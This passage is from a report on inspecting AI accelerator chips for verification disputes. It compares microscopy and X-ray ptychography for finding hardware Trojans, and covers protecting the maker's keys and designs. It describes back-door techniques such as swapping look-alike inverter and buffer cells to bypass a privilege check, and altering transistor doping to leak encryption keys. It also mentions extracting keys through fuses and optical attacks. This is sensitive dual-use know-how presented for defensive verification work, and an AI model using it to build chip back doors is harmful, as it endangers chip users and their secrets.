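*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalysed the same images to test whether poor image quality had caused the misses. Its method locates the vias in each cell and compares them with the average pattern from 50 examples of that cell type. This removes much of the noise. The method found all 24 replaced cells, and on the 28-nanometre chip it reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. But on the 65-nanometre chip it raised more than 5,000 false alarms, because it mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

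Better software could not distinguish every cell type in these images, because five pairs of cell types in the 28-nanometre generation have identical via patterns but do different things. Some of these pairs are an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the value on unchanged. An attacker who swapped them would reverse a signal without changing anything examiners could see in the images.

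Two such swaps are enough to create a serious back door. The researchers designed a small processor with 28-nanometre cells and replaced two of them so that ordinary software always passed the check meant to keep it away from protected functions. Any program might then be able to read the secret keys stored in the processor. They tested the design only in simulation and did not manufacture the chip.

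Designers can make these swaps visible by leaving out the ambiguous cell types. When the researchers left all nine out of their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from every cell in the design. A treaty could require this of new chips, but that would not help with a flagged chip whose maker had already used the ambiguous cells.

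Other changes barely affect a chip's shape. Factories add tiny amounts of other elements to silicon to control how each transistor behaves, a process called doping. *CRESS* (2026) describes an attack that alters only the doping of certain transistors, so that the chip's power draw reveals an encryption key. Ordinary electron microscope images do not show the difference.

Examiners may be able to detect altered doping with passive voltage contrast. The microscope's beam charges the exposed structures, and each one's brightness depends on its electrical connection to the silicon below. Getting uniformly good images of doping across a whole die would probably be expensive and difficult, so this technique is better suited to small, critical regions.

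*Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes using laser logic state imaging to detect dormant malicious circuits. A laser shines through the back of a powered chip, and its reflection shows which parts hold a 0 and which hold a 1. Examiners would have to do this before delayering, while the chip still works.

### From 28 nanometres to an accelerator

These results may not carry over to current accelerators, which have much smaller transistors. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that state which generation they studied. Only four cover FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors introduced around 2012 and used in the H100, and none covers the newest design, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories may have methods well ahead of the published work, but rival states could not easily check them.

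Smaller cells may also be harder to tell apart. The average similarity between the via patterns of different cell types of the same width was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nanometres, where 1 means identical. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts this trend will continue, but it studied only one set of cells from each generation.

The number of false alarms would grow with the size of the chip. If the newer method performed as it did at 28 nanometres, it would flag about 62,000 unmodified cells in an accelerator with a billion cells. Checking them at one minute each would take one person about half a working year. That is manageable for an important dispute, but not every time a seal is found broken.

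### X-rays instead of polishing

X-rays penetrate much deeper into a chip than electrons, which reach only the surface. No existing lens can focus X-rays sharply enough to show the smallest parts of a circuit, so researchers use ptychography, which replaces the lens with computation.

Researchers shine a narrow, laser-like X-ray beam on one spot of the chip, record the pattern it casts on a detector, then move the chip slightly and repeat. The spots overlap, so each part of the circuit contributes to several patterns. A computer then calculates the structure that best fits all the patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

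The sharpest images of a commercial chip have a resolution of 4 nanometres. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) report imaging a 7-nanometre-generation chip in enough detail to study individual transistors. Tiny wobbles in the X-ray beam had been blurring the picture. The team took many short exposures at each spot, used them to work out where the beam had been, and added together those taken with the beam in the same place.

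| Chip | Resolution | Part imaged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm generation, sample cut out | 4 nm | About 130 µm³ | 40 hours |
| 16 nm generation, not cut | 19 nm | Area 40 µm wide | 60 hours |
| 16 nm generation, not cut | 500 nm | Square 0.3 mm wide | 30 hours |
| 130 nm generation, thinned | 75–80 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | 10 hours |

The 4-nanometre image required some damage to the chip. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the researchers first cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair. They scanned 14,000 resolution elements per second, so a 40-hour scan covers a volume of about two billion elements, each 4 nanometres wide.

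If the circuit of an H100 were 5 micrometres thick, it would have a volume of about 4 billion cubic micrometres. Imaging all of it at the same speed would take around 144,000 years. The Swiss Light Source, which produced the X-rays, has since had an upgrade that could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, according to Physics Today (2024). *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) reports that the X-ray station also has new optics for this kind of imaging. Even at 40 times the speed, imaging the whole circuit would take about 3,600 years.

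Levi and Aeppli describe a version for uncut chips. The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, too little to cross a die from edge to edge, so the researchers tilt the chip and rotate it in the beam. In an early test, they planted a small flaw in a design file and found it immediately by comparing the file with the X-ray image.

Their instrument can scan up to 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, which is smaller than an H100 die, and they consider scanning even that area at the highest resolution impractical. They expect future X-ray sources to survey a square centimetre at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours. Scanning an AI accelerator at that rate would take about ten days, but the images would be far too coarse to show single transistors.

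Some preparation is still necessary. *BeST* (2026) exposed the die of a 40-nanometre microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning one region. Too much X-ray exposure can also deform a chip.

These methods mostly rely on a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few countries have. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, produced the 130-nanometre images with a modified electron microscope in an ordinary laboratory. Their detector took just over ten hours to image a region that had taken a previous detector about 240, and the researchers estimate that two hours would have been enough. However, they had to thin the sample to about 12 micrometres, and their images are too coarse for a modern AI chip.

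The Swiss team acknowledged in 2025 that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) proposes speeding them up by exploiting the regular structure of chips. For now, X-rays would be most useful for checking one suspicious spot before anyone decides to destroy the chip.

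### What the images expose

Taking a chip apart should reveal almost nothing about the models it ran, because its working memory is empty by then and the owner can keep the drives. The chip maker has much more to lose, because detailed images of every layer would let a rival reconstruct the circuit. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) quotes Levi's prediction that companies could eventually offer to reverse engineer a chip without destroying it, and even to manufacture it.

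Taking a chip apart can also expose the factory's secrets. Levi and Aeppli report that their images revealed a good deal about how different companies make their chips. Nvidia could consent to an examination that exposed TSMC's manufacturing methods, so investigators might need permission from both. Companies that licensed parts of the design to Nvidia might also object.

Stored data may be readable too. The images would include the chip's first start-up code if that code is built into the circuit. A microscope may also show which fuses the maker has blown, which could reveal the root key. Researchers have used optical attacks to extract keys from FPGAs (chips with reprogrammable circuits). Such attacks may not work on an accelerator, but the maker should plan for them.

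Exposing a root key that is unique to one chip does limited damage. If all chips of a model contain the same secret, such as a key for decrypting firmware, dismantling one chip could compromise all of them. Before it consents, the maker should disclose whether any such secret exists, and ideally it should avoid designs that need one.

### Protecting the maker

Before the examination, the maker can revoke the chip's keys by adding them to a list that every verifier checks. A thief who recovered the root key could not then use it to sign reports that verifiers would accept. The revocation needs a date, so that verifiers still accept reports whose hashes reached the inspectors' server before that date.

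Revocation does not protect old encrypted messages. If a spy recorded encrypted weights on their way to the chip, a key from the dismantled chip might still decrypt them. The chip should therefore erase its keys as well. If the keys are stored in fuses, the maker might be able to blow all the remaining fuses in that area so that they look alike. This would also destroy any evidence in the fuses, so examiners should first record the chip's settings and request a final attestation.

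Both sides can also agree to image only certain regions. The most important are the key store, the circuit that checks firmware signatures and any counters that inspectors rely on. If these occupied 4 square millimetres, imaging them would take about six days at the speed of the 28-nanometre experiment, instead of three and a half years for the whole chip. The maker would keep most of its design secret, including the circuits for fast arithmetic, which are probably worth more to a rival than the imaged regions.

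An attacker who knew the regions in advance would put a back door somewhere else. Inspectors could also image random patches, but imaging a random 1% of the die would take about 13 days and have only about a 1% chance of including one small change. Focusing on circuits that a back door would have to affect is probably more effective, as long as the laboratory also follows the wires leading into them.

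The laboratory can also report only the differences. A sealed computer would compare the images with the design and list the cells that do not match. This comparison does not require the full design. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the dataset from the 2023 experiment, contains only the outlines of each design's cells. With the position and type of each cell, examiners could look for replaced cells without seeing the maker's wiring plan.

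A person would still have to check the flagged cells for false alarms. The computer could show reviewers each flagged cell beside a normal one, in random order and without its location. Reviewers would learn what the cells look like but not how the designers had arranged them. If a difference was real, the two sides could negotiate access to the surrounding circuit. The computer would delete the remaining images once both sides had accepted the report, although this would prevent anyone from reanalysing them later with better software.

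### The limits of a matching circuit

If the images match the design, the laboratory can conclude only that the cells in the regions it examined look right. It cannot rule out altered doping or a cell replaced by one that looks the same. Even a perfect match would not show what the chip computed, because software determines that, and an accelerator's circuit is the same whether it was used to predict the weather or train a forbidden model.

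If polishing removes part of a layer, examiners cannot tell whether that part contained a back door. A second laboratory can only reanalyse the existing images, because the missing part cannot be recovered. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, partly because mistakes in preparation are irreversible.

Before anyone opens the chip, the owner and the accusing state should confirm in writing that they need no more tests on it while it still works. The laboratory should practise the whole procedure on reference chips of the same model. Both sides should watch the delayering and receive hashes of the images as the microscope records them. The maker's rivals do not need copies of the images.

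### Destroying siblings instead

If investigators suspect that the factory tampered with a flagged chip, they may not need to destroy the chip to find out. Factories print each layer of a circuit through a mask, a kind of stencil, and every chip made with an altered mask has the same alteration. Examiners can therefore take apart another chip from the same batch and keep the flagged one for other tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors do a similar check before any dispute, confirming that a few randomly selected chips match the intended design.

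An unused sibling has never held anyone's weights or data, and the operator loses only the price of a new chip. The laboratory can also repeat a failed test on another sibling. But examining more siblings does not help if the microscope cannot show the alteration, because the same two cells will look alike in every chip.

A factory could also mix a few altered chips into a batch of unaltered ones. If 5% were altered, investigators would have to dismantle 59 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip (the formula is the same as for replayed segments). At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.8 million, and imaging 4 square millimetres of each would take one microscope a year. Finding no alteration would still not clear the flagged chip, which might be one of the few altered ones or might have been tampered with after it left the factory.

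Using sibling chips does not protect the maker's design, because they all have the same layout. Each additional chip also gives a dishonest examiner another chance to photograph a region the maker wants kept secret. The maker's representatives should therefore count the chips, watch the work and see the fragments destroyed.
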